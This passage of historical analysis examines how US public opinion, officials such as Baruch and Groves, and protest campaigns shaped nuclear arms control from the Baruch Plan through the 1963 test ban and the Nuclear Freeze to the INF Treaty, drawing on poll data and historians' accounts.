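Baruch took more interest in polls than anyone else in the negotiations. Zaidi and Dafoe write that by September 1946 he was obsessed with even the smallest shifts in support for his plan. He received detailed press reviews, some prepared by Groves's staff. To anticipate criticism from foundations and campaign groups that favoured control, he kept in touch with them.

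His team also used the press to say what it did not want to say officially. When Gromyko made his counter-proposal, the Americans thought it was too early to reject it openly, so they leaked a series of stories, attributed to "anonymous but reliable sources", that the US delegation could not accept the Soviet plan. The public heard that the plan was unacceptable before the two sides had properly discussed it.

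Baruch concluded from his reading of public opinion that he was vulnerable on disarmament, because people liked the idea. He asked several times for permission to discuss general disarmament at the UN, mainly to stop the Soviets from exploiting the issue. Truman refused, and the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, raised it that autumn.

By then Baruch no longer expected an agreement. When one of his advisers suggested to Gromyko that they end the talks, Baruch rebuked the adviser and said they had to continue "until the people generally come to the opinion we have". Polls that autumn found growing support for building bombs and growing hostility to the Soviet Union, and Baruch asked for permission to finish the talks by the end of the year.

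Baruch clearly wanted to change public opinion, but how much he changed it is harder to tell. The share of Americans who expected the Soviet Union to cooperate with the United States averaged about 48 percent late in the war, 37 percent from October 1945 to December 1946, and 22 percent from 1947 to 1949. Quarrels over Poland, Germany and Iran, rather than Baruch's efforts, could explain much of that fall.

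Graham concludes that events changed people's minds directly and that opinion did not spread downwards from the elite. His main evidence is that college graduates, who followed the subject more closely, stayed more supportive of international control than everyone else until about 1948. This counts against a slow spread from informed people to the rest, but officials could still have reached everybody at once through newspapers and radio. In Zaller's model, heavy coverage is what allows a message to change the views of inattentive people.

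Baruch's advantage is clearer in his dispute with Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, who publicly attacked the plan in September 1946. Wallace had already complained to Truman that it asked the Soviets to disclose their scientific progress and uranium supplies, their only two bargaining advantages, before the Americans decided whether to continue. Baruch organised a counter-attack that portrayed Wallace as an appeaser, and Wallace lost his job. About 40 percent of the public had heard of Wallace's criticism of US foreign policy, and four-fifths of those people sided with Byrnes. Graham thinks Wallace would have done better to ask for a one-year halt in making bombs, which slightly more people supported than opposed that November.

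### Secrecy and General Groves

Groves had more control over information than anyone else. During the war he had compartmentalized the Manhattan Project so that few people knew more than their own part of it. Because he had kept facts from his opponents, he could win arguments after the war by saying, usually correctly, that they did not have all the facts.

General Leslie Groves's estimates of when the Soviet Union would get the bomb mattered most. From November 1945 he usually said twenty years. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran much of America's wartime science, had advised in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. Secrecy rules kept them and the physicist Leo Szilard from making their case fully. Groves's confidence rested partly on a secret effort to buy up the world's uranium. In December 1945 he claimed that the United States and its partners controlled 97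 percent of world output. Because he did not disclose the effort, few people could question whether it would work. It failed because the Soviets found enough uranium, and they tested a bomb in August 1949.

Truman believed in early 1946 that the American atomic monopoly would last a long time, and Zaidi and Dafoe attribute this belief directly to Groves. This belief made international control look like a bad deal, since the United States would be giving up a monopoly it expected to keep for decades.

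Groves's access to secrets gave him authority with the president, but polls suggest it gave him hardly any with the public, at least on how soon other countries could make the bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe quote a historian who thought, on the contrary, that Groves's predictions carried more weight with the public than anyone else's. Eberhart (1947) reported on long interviews from the summer of 1946 in which people were asked how soon other countries could make the bomb. At least a quarter had no answer, but only 5 percent said ten years or more, or "a long time", and 2 percent said never. In October 1947 about 60 percent thought the Soviet Union was already making bombs in quantity. They were wrong too, but they overestimated Soviet progress, whereas Groves had underestimated it.

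Secrecy also kept Americans from knowing what they would give up under a treaty. In January 1946, military planners designed an attack that needed 196 bombs, but at the end of that year the country had about seven. Truman himself was shocked when Lilienthal told him in 1947 how few there were. People also knew little about what atomic war would do to them. When Groves told a public hearing in autumn 1945 that it would "only" cause 40 million American casualties, the audience was horrified.

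### The spy stories of February 1946

In February 1946 newspapers reported that Soviet spies had sought atomic secrets in Canada and the United States. The reports relied on a confidential source. Some historians suspect it was Groves, while others suspect someone at the FBI or the Justice Department. The stories helped Groves, who wanted the military to keep control of atomic energy at home and saw little merit in sharing it abroad.

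Zaidi and Dafoe say the stories greatly reduced public and elite support for international control. In Washington, support grew for a bill to put the military in charge of atomic energy, and Truman declined to back civilian control. Even some scientists became less willing to support international control, as rumours spread that a congressional committee would investigate staff at the Oak Ridge uranium plant.

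In March 1946, however, 72 percent of Americans still wanted the UN to pass and enforce a law against making atomic bombs anywhere, and 75 percent wanted international inspectors who could search any property in any country. The share who wanted to keep the secret of the bomb rose from 64 percent in October 1945 to 68 percent in April 1946 and 75 percent in October 1946. The spy stories may explain some of that rise. But in the same weeks, the Soviet Union missed a deadline to withdraw its troops from Iran and Churchill gave his "iron curtain" speech, so the polls can't isolate the effect of the spy stories.

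### The atomic scientists' campaign

The scientists who had built the bomb were the main independent source of information about it. By the end of 1945 they had formed groups across the country to campaign for international control, and about thirty had gone to Washington to lobby. They gave interviews, radio talks and lectures, and founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* to warn of the danger. Their new fame helped get people to listen, and Oppenheimer brought many of their ideas into the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

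They spent much of their effort disputing the idea that there was a secret to keep. They explained that scientists everywhere knew the basic physics, and that another country would mainly need money, industry and skilled people to build a bomb. Truman made a similar point in his message to Congress. Time's *International Heads Up* described this as having "changed everything", because it moved the debate away from the unreal question of whether to share the secret with the Russians. But a year later, more people wanted to keep the secret than when Truman spoke.

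Eberhart's interviews help explain why. Ninety-eight percent of Americans had heard of the bomb, but a third could not say what the United Nations was for, even in terms as vague as "to work for peace". Most of those who did know about the UN opposed giving it control of the bomb, and most of them thought this meant giving the secret to foreigners. Many had just said other countries would soon have the bomb anyway, but did not connect the two ideas. Eberhart, writing in the scientists' *Bulletin*, warned that repeating the facts would not necessarily make people more concerned.

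Fear had little effect either. Half of the people in her report said they were not worried about the bomb at all, and only a quarter admitted they were. Most of the others did not deny the danger but said they could do nothing about it, or that it was a job for the government or for scientists. One said he picked apples for a dollar a bushel and had no need to worry.

The scientists also had political problems. Officials found them naive. The diplomat George Kennan called them "as innocent as six-year-old maidens" in politics, and Truman called Oppenheimer a "cry-baby scientist" after a meeting in which Oppenheimer talked of having blood on his hands. Their foreign friends and progressive politics made them easy to accuse of disloyalty. The fight over the domestic atomic energy bill left them less time to work on international control. It also divided them, because Oppenheimer and other senior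 figures supported a version that most of the others opposed. The spy stories and Baruch's appointment took them by surprise.

Graham writes that the scientists never studied public opinion as Baruch did. Many of them said openly that the United States should not have bombed Japan's cities, when 85 percent of the public approved of the bombing. In an informal wartime poll of Manhattan Project scientists in Chicago, only 15 percent had favoured using the bomb in whatever way would make Japan surrender. Graham thinks this disagreement with the public damaged the scientists' credibility on international control, which is plausible, but he has no survey that tests it.

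### Polls that pulled in different directions

In September 1945, about 70 percent of Americans opposed sharing the secret of the bomb with other countries, yet 90 percent thought the United States could not keep it for long. People could consistently hold both views, since they may value a lead even if it lasts only a few years. But the responses from Eberhart's respondents suggest that many people had not considered the two questions together.

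The October polls differ more sharply, with only 17 percent supporting international control through the UN Security Council and 67 percent wanting the major powers to agree never to use atomic bombs as weapons. The wording probably explains much of this gap. An October question in Graham's collection asked whether to put "the secret of making atomic bombs" under the Security Council or let the United States keep it. If the 17 percent figure comes from that question, it measures willingness to hand over a secret and is weak evidence about support for international control in general. The 72 percent who wanted a UN law against atomic bombs five months later also supported a kind of international control.

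Americans could have promised not to use the bomb and still kept both the secret and the weapons. The National WWII Museum's *Should Atomic Bombs Never Be Used as a Weapon?* describes an October 1945 poll, probably the same one, as showing that nearly 70 percent believed nobody should ever use atomic weapons again. That is a stronger view than support for an agreement between the powers, and in 1947 a majority of Americans were willing to start an atomic war.

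The best evidence comes from a question that interviewers asked three times. They described what international control might require and asked people whether they would still favour it.

| What international control would require | February 1947 (% in favour) | October 1947 (% in favour) | October 1949 (% in favour) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Letting UN inspectors check every country, including the US | 67 | 79 | 77 |
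| Ending US production of atomic bombs | 53 | 59 | 68 |
| Putting US atomic factories under an international agency | 51 | 55 | 54 |
| Destroying all existing US bombs | 39 | 40 | 57 |
| Giving the agency all the information it needs | 40 | 41 | 45 |

*Source: Graham.*

Support was strong for inspection but fairly weak for anything that would have ended the United States' lead. Americans were no more willing to give information to an international agency than to destroy their bombs, and by 1949 they were less willing. Support for destroying the bombs rose by 17 points in the 1949 figures, which came after the news of the Soviet test. The rise could be due to that news or to a slight change in the question, which now said that "all other countries" would accept the same terms.

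Officials could therefore find public support for almost any position, which gave them a good deal of freedom to choose which opinions to follow. They could cite the demand for inspection to argue for a treaty, or the wish to keep the secret to argue against one. Time reported that Gallup had also found 70 percent wanted to go on making bombs, up from 61 percent in May 1946, even though fewer people than before thought developing the bomb had been a good idea.

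### Would any plan have succeeded?

Better-informed officials and a calmer debate would probably not have changed the outcome. Zaidi and Dafoe think the public played a real part in the failure, but they still call it "overdetermined", meaning that several causes would each have been enough to produce it.

One cause of the deadlock over international control of atomic weapons was disagreement about which steps should come first. The Americans wanted to see Soviet resources before giving up their bombs, and the Soviets wanted the bombs gone first. Either order would have left one side exposed for a time. Inspections open enough to reassure Washington would also have shown American bombers where Soviet atomic plants were, and might have threatened the stability of Stalin's government.

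Neither leader was very committed to an agreement in any case. Stalin had fully backed building a Soviet bomb after August 1945, and forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given it up. Truman had lost interest by the middle of 1946. According to Wu, the talks took place while communist governments were taking power across eastern Europe and the two countries were becoming rivals almost everywhere.

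This explanation is convincing for the Soviet side, because American polls could hardly have changed Stalin's mind and he did not have to worry about voters. But Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge that it rests on fewer sources than the American history does. Nobody can know how Stalin would have responded to the original Acheson–Lilienthal plan, because the United States never formally offered it.

Rival interests explain American behaviour less well. If the administration had stopped believing in control by mid-1946, it had no diplomatic reason to keep negotiating until December, but it did have a domestic one. Negotiations had raised hopes at home, and officials wanted the public to blame the Soviet Union when the talks failed. The same motive may explain why Baruch would not compromise on the veto. Critics such as Acheson and Wallace thought the veto was irrelevant, since the other countries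 could act against a violator, or even go to war, whatever the Security Council decided. But abolishing the veto was popular, and Baruch had told the public that it was essential. The British physicist P. M. S. Blackett later called the plan a considerable victory for American diplomacy because it made the Soviet Union look like the only obstacle to peace.

Even in the United States, public opinion did not always determine policy. A small majority of Americans supported international ownership of atomic factories, but uranium-mine owners lobbied Baruch, who was sympathetic, and the Baruch Plan reduced the UN authority's role. Graham infers from his four cases of arms control that a majority below 60 percent rarely defeats organised opponents with access to decision-makers. This case fits that pattern, although four cases are too few to establish such an exact threshold.

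After the Soviet atomic test, officials expected Americans to react with hysteria. Graham thinks they were wrong, and that this mistake was a major reason for the decisions to enlarge the atomic stockpile and build the hydrogen bomb. Before Truman announced his decision on the hydrogen bomb in early 1950, 49 percent of people said the United States should try again for an agreement with Russia before trying to make the bomb. After the announcement, 69 percent wanted to try again for an agreement covering both atomic and hydrogen bombs. Graham treats this as a dramatic change of opinion. But the second question no longer asked people to delay the hydrogen bomb, which made it easier to favor an agreement and may explain some of the 20-point increase.

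## How protest campaigns pressed for nuclear limits

The atomic scientists of 1945 had mostly lobbied officials and explained physics to the public. Over the next four decades, two much larger campaigns brought in parents, churches, unions and town meetings. The first tried to stop nuclear tests, and in 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning all but underground tests. The second, which began in 1980, asked the two superpowers to freeze their arsenals. They never agreed to a freeze, but in 1987 they agreed to destroy a whole class of missiles. Historians disagree about how much credit protesters deserve for either treaty.

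### Fallout and the demand to stop testing

In early 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, in the Pacific. Its designers expected a force of 8 megatons, but it produced 15, about a thousand times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. Radioactive dust fell on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and one of its crew died. A bomb of that size could make about 5,000 square miles dangerous to human life, according to a military analysis in Burr and Montford's *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (2003), a collection of declassified documents.

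President Dwight Eisenhower's administration responded mainly with publicity, including a half-hour television film of an earlier test. Graham's thesis lists some real concessions to public concern, such as scientific studies of fallout and a promise not to build bigger hydrogen bombs. But Eisenhower confirmed his opposition to a test ban in June 1954 and held that position for about three years.

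Norman Cousins, a magazine editor, became the campaign's best-connected organiser. He helped persuade Adlai Stevenson, the Democratic candidate for president in 1956, to make nuclear testing an issue, as Wittner recounts in *Norman Cousins and the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963*. Stevenson said the United States should stop testing large hydrogen bombs, but he often failed to add that the Soviet Union would have to stop too. Eisenhower attacked him on this point and won 41 states. Most people who wrote to Stevenson or the White House about testing supported Stevenson's proposal, so the letters were a poor guide to what voters thought.

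In 1957 Cousins helped found the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, known as SANE, which introduced itself with a newspaper advertisement signed by 48 prominent Americans. The chemist Linus Pauling collected thousands of scientists' signatures on a petition against nuclear testing and gave it to the United Nations in January 1958. He later won the Nobel Peace Prize, which was announced on the day the test ban took effect. EBSCO says the timing was no coincidence.

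### A halt by one country or by both

Graham found that much of the apparent fluctuation in public opinion on nuclear testing in these years disappears when poll questions about stopping American tests are separated from those about an agreement with the Soviet Union. From 1946 to 1963, on average, about 60 percent wanted American tests to continue, while 67 percent supported a ban that would bind both countries.

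In 1955 and 1956, interviewers asked Americans whether their country should stop testing hydrogen bombs, and 80 percent said it should not. The interviewers then asked those people whether it would be a good idea for all countries to agree to stop, and 62 percent said yes. Including the 15 percent who wanted to stop regardless of what other countries did, about 65 percent of Americans would probably have accepted a mutual ban.

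People learned a great deal about fallout, whether from campaigners or from the news. The share with fairly detailed knowledge of it rose from 17 percent in 1955 to 56 percent in 1961, the largest gain Graham found on any nuclear subject. This knowledge had little effect on support for testing. In 1961, 61 percent thought the air did not yet contain enough radiation to be dangerous, and in most polls only 10 to 20 percent of the public gave fallout as a reason to stop tests or support a ban. The public may have underestimated the danger, since a US government study in 2001 tentatively linked fallout from the tests of the 1950s to more than 11,000 deaths.

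Graham criticises campaigners for talking about fallout and a halt to American tests when most people wanted a mutual ban. This is a fair criticism of Stevenson, but less so of SANE, whose first advertisement asked all countries to stop testing.

### The pause in testing and its collapse

Eisenhower moved towards a test ban in 1957 and 1958, and the three nuclear powers stopped testing in autumn 1958 while they negotiated. Wittner considers public concern a key factor in this pause. Declassified documents suggest that American officials worried more about opinion abroad than at home.

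In April 1958, weeks after the Soviet Union announced it would stop testing, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles warned that the United States could lose Japan, Germany and Britain as allies. He asked his advisers whether better weapons were worth "the moral isolation of the United States". The following January he refused to give up the goal of a complete ban, even if there was only a one in a hundred chance that Moscow would accept American terms, because Washington would get the blame for ending the talks. Protest movements in allied countries may therefore have influenced American policy more than American protesters did.

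Other changes had little to do with protest. By 1957 the United States had shown that it could test large bombs underground, so it would lose less by giving up tests in the atmosphere. Lewis Strauss, a leading opponent of a ban, left his post as head of the Atomic Energy Commission in 1958.

The pause had weak support in the United States because no treaty bound the Soviet Union. When the Soviets began testing again in 1961, President John F. Kennedy soon resumed American tests. Eighty-two percent of Americans approved of his decision, according to a survey reported in Harris's *Test-Ban Pact Has Cautious Support Of 73% of Americans, Poll Shows* (1963). The two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

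In response to the new tests, women in 60 American cities held a one-day strike against the arms race on 1 November 1961. According to Robinson (2021), in *The Power of Women Strike for Peace*, organisers estimated that 50,000 took part, but a historian who belonged to the movement could not confirm the figure. The group that grew out of the strike campaigned against radioactive strontium in milk. Its members wore hats and white gloves to demonstrations and often brought their children. The group kept no membership lists that investigators could seize. When a congressional committee looking for communists questioned 14 of its leaders in December 1962, supporters handed the witnesses roses, and the committee came out of the hearings looking foolish.

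### Why testing continued underground

The main obstacle to a complete ban was the fear of cheating. Instruments can detect an explosion in the atmosphere from far away, but the seismic waves from an underground explosion can be hard to distinguish from those of a small earthquake. In 1958, scientists from both sides met in Geneva and concluded that a network of 170 monitoring posts could detect 90 percent of underground tests down to five kilotons, about a third of the Hiroshima bomb. Someone might still have to visit the site of a suspicious tremor to find out what caused it.

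American scientists then announced that new data made detection look much harder. The Air Force had overestimated how many small earthquakes occurred in the Soviet Union, but its work was so secret that nobody found the error for several years. Meanwhile, the two sides argued over how many inspections to allow. The United States first wanted 20 a year and later 8 to 10, and Kennedy was willing to consider five or six. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered two or three. He wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position".

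Cousins helped keep the talks going. As Kennedy's unofficial messenger, he persuaded an angry Khrushchev in April 1963 that the quarrel over numbers was an honest misunderstanding. He then urged Kennedy to give a speech calling for an end to the Cold War, and wrote a draft. After Kennedy gave the speech in June, Khrushchev called it the best by any president since Roosevelt, and the three governments agreed to meet in Moscow.

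A complete ban also lacked the votes in the US Senate. A private count that spring found it ten votes short of the required two-thirds, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, wanted to keep testing everywhere. Allowing underground tests got round both obstacles, because nobody would have to inspect Soviet territory and the American weapons laboratories could keep testing. Negotiators then reached agreement in only 12 days, according to the John F. Kennedy Presidential Library's *Limited Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. But Burr and Montford point out that the treaty made underground tests routine, which helped both superpowers keep developing new weapons.

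Graham believes that Kennedy might have held out for a broader ban if he had known how popular a mutual ban was. Kennedy learned this only after choosing the limited version, and several of his advisers thought he regretted the choice. Even so, public support would not have solved the problem of inspections. More than a third of those who favoured a ban in July 1963 attached conditions, most often that there be inspections or that Russia keep its word. But Khrushchev would not sign a complete ban that required inspections.

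### Kennedy's publicity drive

Kennedy told aides that getting the treaty through the Senate would be "almost in the nature of a miracle", according to the thesis *John F. Kennedy and the Summer of Peace, 1963*. His administration therefore ran its own campaign, working with a Citizens Committee for a Nuclear Test Ban that Cousins directed behind the scenes. On 7 August, two days after the signing, Kennedy thanked the committee for helping to sway the public and discussed its next advertisements. He secretly recorded the meeting, but much of the recording is hard to hear, according to the Miller Center's *Meetings*.

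Polls do not support the claim that this drive turned the public around. The Kennedy Library writes that the president convinced "a fearful public", and Waging Nonviolence (2013) credits organisers with a shift in opinion that August. But on 8 July, a week before the Moscow talks began, Harris reported that 73 percent of Americans favoured a test ban and 17 percent opposed one. After the signing, support ranged from the sixties to more than 80 percent in different polls. Although most of the public already supported a ban, the drive may have reassured some of the 26 percent whose approval had been conditional.

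The treaty did not lead most Americans to trust the Soviet Union. In November 1963, 73 percent said it did not mean that Russia had become more peaceful. The *Summer of Peace* thesis argues that Kennedy's campaign made peaceful coexistence a popular position, but Americans seem to have wanted an agreement with a country they still distrusted.

The drive probably mattered more in the Senate. Twenty-three senators regularly voted against Kennedy on related issues, so opponents needed only about a dozen more to block the treaty. Graham argues that the polls published that summer persuaded wavering senators they had nothing to gain from fighting the treaty. Kennedy also won over the Joint Chiefs by promising to conduct more underground tests and stay ready to resume atmospheric tests. According to a record of the debate in the CIA's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963), all but one of the witnesses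 at the committee hearings thought the United States was ahead in nuclear weapons, so senators could feel fairly safe. On 24 September the Senate approved the treaty 80 to 19.

### How much protest contributed to the test ban

Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, credited Women Strike for Peace, SANE and Pauling, rather than "the arms controllers inside government", with persuading the president to support the treaty. Wiesner was close to the decision, but his remark comes from a 1970 magazine article, and other witnesses and historians stress different causes.

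An essay in the *New York Review of Books* expressed doubt that public opinion alone would have produced the Limited Test Ban Treaty, pointing to the shock of the Cuban missile crisis and Khrushchev's need to escape the cost of the arms race. Wenger and Gerber (1999), in *John F. Kennedy and the Limited Test Ban Treaty*, credit Kennedy's persistence. Declassified documents show that Kennedy was also very worried about China, which was close to having a bomb. He told his negotiator in Moscow to find out whether Khrushchev would consider joint action against the Chinese programme, but Khrushchev was not interested.

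The missile crisis and China help explain why the two leaders wanted a treaty. Protest better explains why they could settle for this one. A ban on tests in the atmosphere did little to slow the arms race or stop China, which tested its first bomb a year later, but it removed most of the fallout that people had been protesting about. It also removed the protesters' best argument. A history of the years 1963 to 1980 is titled *From Activism to Apathy*. Underground testing continued for decades, and in 1999 the Senate rejected a treaty banning all tests.

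### Randall Forsberg's freeze

Nuclear protest revived as relations between the superpowers worsened. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, the US Senate never approved the SALT II arms treaty. Ronald Reagan became president in 1981, began a large weapons programme, and appointed officials who talked openly about fighting and winning a nuclear war.

Randall Forsberg, a young defence researcher, had already written the proposal that most of the protesters adopted. Several peace groups wanted the United States to stop building nuclear weapons even if the Soviet Union did not. In December 1979 she told them that most Americans would agree with them if they also asked the Soviet Union to stop. Her *Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race*, published in April 1980, asked both countries to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. She told a reporter for Time's *Thinking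 About The Unthinkable* that she wanted a goal that was "simple, effective and bilateral". Her proposal avoided the mistake Stevenson had made in 1956.

The organisers wanted to look respectable, so they put their headquarters in St. Louis, far from the peace groups of the East Coast, and planned to win over churches, unions and professional bodies before entering electoral politics. Local activists moved faster, Wittner writes in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, and put a freeze on the ballot in western Massachusetts in November 1980. It won in 59 of 62 towns, including most of those that voted for Reagan. One organiser told WGBH, in *Nuclear Freeze at the Local Level*, that the vote was "a marvelous tool for educating people".

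On 12 June 1982, protesters marched through New York to Central Park. Wittner puts the crowd at nearly a million, while Macmillan's *Calling to Halt* gives about three-quarters of a million. Either figure would make it the largest political demonstration in American history up to then. That autumn, voters in ten states and 37 cities and counties, about a third of the national electorate, could vote on a nuclear freeze. It won in nine of the states and all but three of the localities.

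In five national polls in 1983, an average of 72 percent supported a nuclear freeze and 20 percent opposed it, almost the same as in 1982. Much of this support was probably shallow. In a Newsweek poll in March 1982, 60 percent favoured a freeze, but 43 percent did not know about the campaign.

Support also depended on whether people thought the Soviet Union would cheat. In California, a television advertisement against the freeze claimed that the Soviets would not honour it and that nobody could verify it. The state's freeze measure passed by only 52 to 48 percent. The result suggests that support shrank when people heard the opposing case, although California's voters were not a national sample and the campaign was about more than verification.

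Religious leaders gave people conflicting cues. The Catholic bishops and the evangelist Billy Graham opposed the arms race, while Jerry Falwell, head of the conservative Moral Majority, campaigned against the freeze and published a "ballot" in newspapers with three leading questions. Evangelical Christians still favoured a freeze by more than three to one, according to a Gallup poll cited by Maar in *A Force to be Reckoned With*. This fits Guisinger and Saunders's finding that messages have less effect on people whose views are already settled, though some evangelicals may have followed Graham instead.

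### How the White House responded

Maar's research in Reagan's presidential library shows that officials took the campaign seriously. In April 1982 the national security adviser, William Clark, wrote that the freeze might be the administration's most important national security "opportunity and challenge". Another official, Red Cavaney, warned that it would be very hard to neutralise the movement completely. He advised colleagues not to mock its supporters, because their beliefs might rest on strong moral feelings. A third official proposed taking over the word "freeze" to win supporters away from the campaign.

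The administration set up a group to counter the movement, with members from the Pentagon, the State Department and the CIA. Robert McFarlane, who led it, later told Wittner that officials feared the freeze could lead Congress to deny money for new weapons and could hurt Reagan in the 1984 election. They sent speakers around the country and worked with local opponents of the ballot measures. One anonymous memo in the White House files suggested using the issue of abortion to divide the Catholic bishops' supporters.

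Reagan's message changed too. On 17 April 1982, the day after Cavaney's memo, he said on the radio that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and he told protesters he was with them. But that autumn he claimed that foreign agents had helped start the freeze campaign. The chairman of the House Intelligence Committee said the FBI and CIA had no evidence that the Soviets controlled it, and a declassified FBI report later confirmed this.

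In March 1983, while the House of Representatives was debating a freeze, Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down incoming missiles. Maar sees this as a way to take over the protesters' promise of safety. Some evidence supports that view. In July 1982, the physicist Edward Teller had written to Reagan that such technology would be a "uniquely effective reply" to supporters of a freeze. But Reagan also disliked nuclear weapons and wanted a defence against them, so the protests may have affected the timing more than the idea.

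The House passed a nonbinding nuclear freeze resolution in May 1983 that left the American and Soviet governments to decide "when and how" a freeze would begin. A week later Congress approved money for the MX, a new missile with ten warheads. Members could therefore tell voters they supported a freeze and still vote for the arms build-up. The Senate rejected the resolution later that year.

The movement then lost momentum. In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, which made an agreement with Moscow harder to defend. In November about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war in Kansas, and officials used the discussion that followed to argue that Reagan's policies were the best way to prevent such a war. The Democrats put the freeze in their 1984 platform, but their candidate, Walter Mondale, did not make arms control a central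 issue, and Reagan easily won re-election. News coverage had already declined, and in 1987 the campaign merged with SANE.

### Protest, military pressure and Gorbachev

In December 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. It required both countries to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf, the sociologist David Meyer and Wittner credit protest with helping to draw governments into arms talks. Other historians credit Reagan's military build-up, his hatred of nuclear weapons, or Gorbachev.

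Wittner's best evidence about Reagan is a remark from the autumn of 1983. Reagan told his secretary of state that "if things get hotter and hotter and arms control remains an issue," perhaps he should propose to the Soviet leader that they eliminate all nuclear weapons. Gorbachev cannot have prompted the remark, because he took power more than a year later. It suggests that Reagan was thinking about public pressure, but he had been attracted to the idea of a world without nuclear weapons before, and the remark led to no agreement at the time.

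The case for military pressure starts with Reagan's 1981 "zero option", an offer not to deploy new American missiles in Western Europe if the Soviets scrapped the ones they had aimed at it. Moscow refused, NATO began deploying its missiles in late 1983, and four years later Gorbachev accepted roughly what his predecessors had turned down. On this view, the freeze would have removed the Soviets' reason to bargain by cancelling the American missiles in advance, as Reagan argued.

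But the zero option may have been a response to protest. *The SDI a further challenge for the US anti nuclear movement* reports that until the end of 1981 the White House was more worried about demonstrations in Europe than about the movement at home. Many observers thought Reagan had made the offer expecting Moscow to reject it. If so, pressure from protesters led the administration to propose something it did not expect to carry out, and Gorbachev then took it up.

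Military pressure also does not explain some of what Gorbachev did very well. He stopped Soviet nuclear tests in 1985 without waiting for the United States, which continued testing. He may have wanted to save money, but a leader responding mainly to American strength could have done that without such a public gesture. Gorbachev said that his new approach had absorbed the demands of scientists, doctors and antiwar groups, and he met often with Western campaigners. He had a reason to flatter them, so his word is not proof, but Wittner notes that Gorbachev's advisers also described the movement as a strong influence.

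The timing suggests that protest had more effect on Reagan's language and his interest in talks than on the INF Treaty. His language softened in April 1982, when the freeze movement was growing fast and Leonid Brezhnev still led the Soviet Union. The treaty came five years later, when the American movement had faded but Moscow had a leader who wanted a deal. The American campaign probably didn't prompt the negotiations on long-range weapons, though, because Reagan had announced them in the autumn of 1981, before the freeze reached Congress.

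Wittner overstates the freeze campaign's success when he writes that it had achieved its objectives by the early 1990s. The superpowers did stop testing and reduce their arsenals, but by then the Cold War was over and the Soviet Union was collapsing. Maar makes the more modest claim that the campaign's popularity worked against it, because politicians could borrow its language without accepting its policy.

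### How scientists reached Soviet leaders

Soviet leaders did not have to fear losing an election, so protest could not influence them as it influenced Congress. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), Matthew Evangelista argues that contacts between scientists offered another way to influence them. Researchers from both sides had met since 1957 at the Pugwash conferences, a series of private meetings on nuclear weapons. According to Graham, one such meeting around the time Kennedy took office helped Soviet and American scientists discuss a test ban.

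In Evangelista's account, outsiders could not easily reach the leaders of a centralised state, but the state could change policy quickly once an idea reached them. A Soviet scientist who knew the leader could bring him a proposal from a Western colleague. If the leader liked it, he could act without the approval of an elected legislature. An American scientist could find a sympathetic senator much more easily, but that senator then had to persuade dozens of others.

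Gorbachev's adviser Yevgeny Velikhov, a physicist, had this kind of access. In 1986 he helped arrange for American seismologists, working with a private environmental group, to install instruments near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. Khrushchev had refused to let in more than a few inspectors because of what they might see. Soviet officials were now letting foreigners monitor the site without a treaty, which weakened the argument that Moscow would never accept verification.

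Contacts between Soviet and American scientists could not replace a willing leader. The scientists had been meeting for almost thirty years by then, but they had never had nearly this much access under earlier leaders. The contacts also could not change American policy by themselves. The Reagan administration refused to join Gorbachev's halt to testing, and the Soviet Union resumed its tests in February 1987.

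### When protest seems to have mattered

Both campaigns did better when they asked for limits on both superpowers. Most of the public disagreed with Stevenson and the supporters of a one-sided halt but agreed with Forsberg and the supporters of the 1963 treaty. Today's AI protest groups face a similar choice between demanding a halt in one country and demanding a halt in all of them. The drawback of a mutual demand is that a government can agree with it and then blame the other side when nothing happens.

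Protesters also had more influence when they could threaten something officials needed. Dulles needed allies, and McFarlane needed Congress to pay for missiles. The threat was weaker when politicians could satisfy voters with a gesture, as the House did in 1983.

A leader who wanted an agreement could turn public support into policy. Kennedy used Cousins to reach Khrushchev and to win over the Senate. Reagan had no similar need for Forsberg in 1982, and the Soviet Union had no leader then who might have made an offer that was hard to refuse. When Gorbachev came to power three years later, the mass movement was already shrinking.

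Finally, the limits had to be acceptable to the military. The test ban let the laboratories keep testing underground, and the INF Treaty let the superpowers keep their long-range missiles. A freeze would have stopped testing, production and deployment all at once and offered the Joint Chiefs nothing in return.

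## Why majority support has often failed to produce treaties

Graham describes four stages an arms treaty has to get through. A president takes up the idea, governments negotiate an agreement, the Senate approves it, and the countries carry it out. Of the four American efforts he studied between 1945 and 1980, all got through the first stage, three produced an agreement, two won the Senate's approval, and only the 1963 test ban was carried out. The public supported only parts of the earliest effort, which sought international control of atomic energy. Most Americans favoured negotiating in the other three cases, so public support was evidently not enough. Page and Ogilvie-White (2020) reach a similar view of mass protest in *Living with the Bomb*. They think it may have helped start some negotiations but did disappointingly little to limit arsenals.

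### How often governments do what the public wants

The best-known evidence that American governments ignore ordinary people comes from Gilens and Page, in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). Page had co-written the 1983 study that found policy often moved in the same direction as public opinion. The later study tests whether that match shows influence. If middle-income and rich people both want a tax cut and Congress passes one, a researcher who measured only middle-income opinion would credit middle-income people, even if only the rich had influenced the decision.

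Gilens and his assistants collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked whether people favoured a specific change in federal policy. For each question, they estimated support at the middle of the income distribution and at the 90th percentile, where households earned about $146,000 in 2012 dollars. They also counted the powerful interest groups on each side and checked whether the government made the change within four years.

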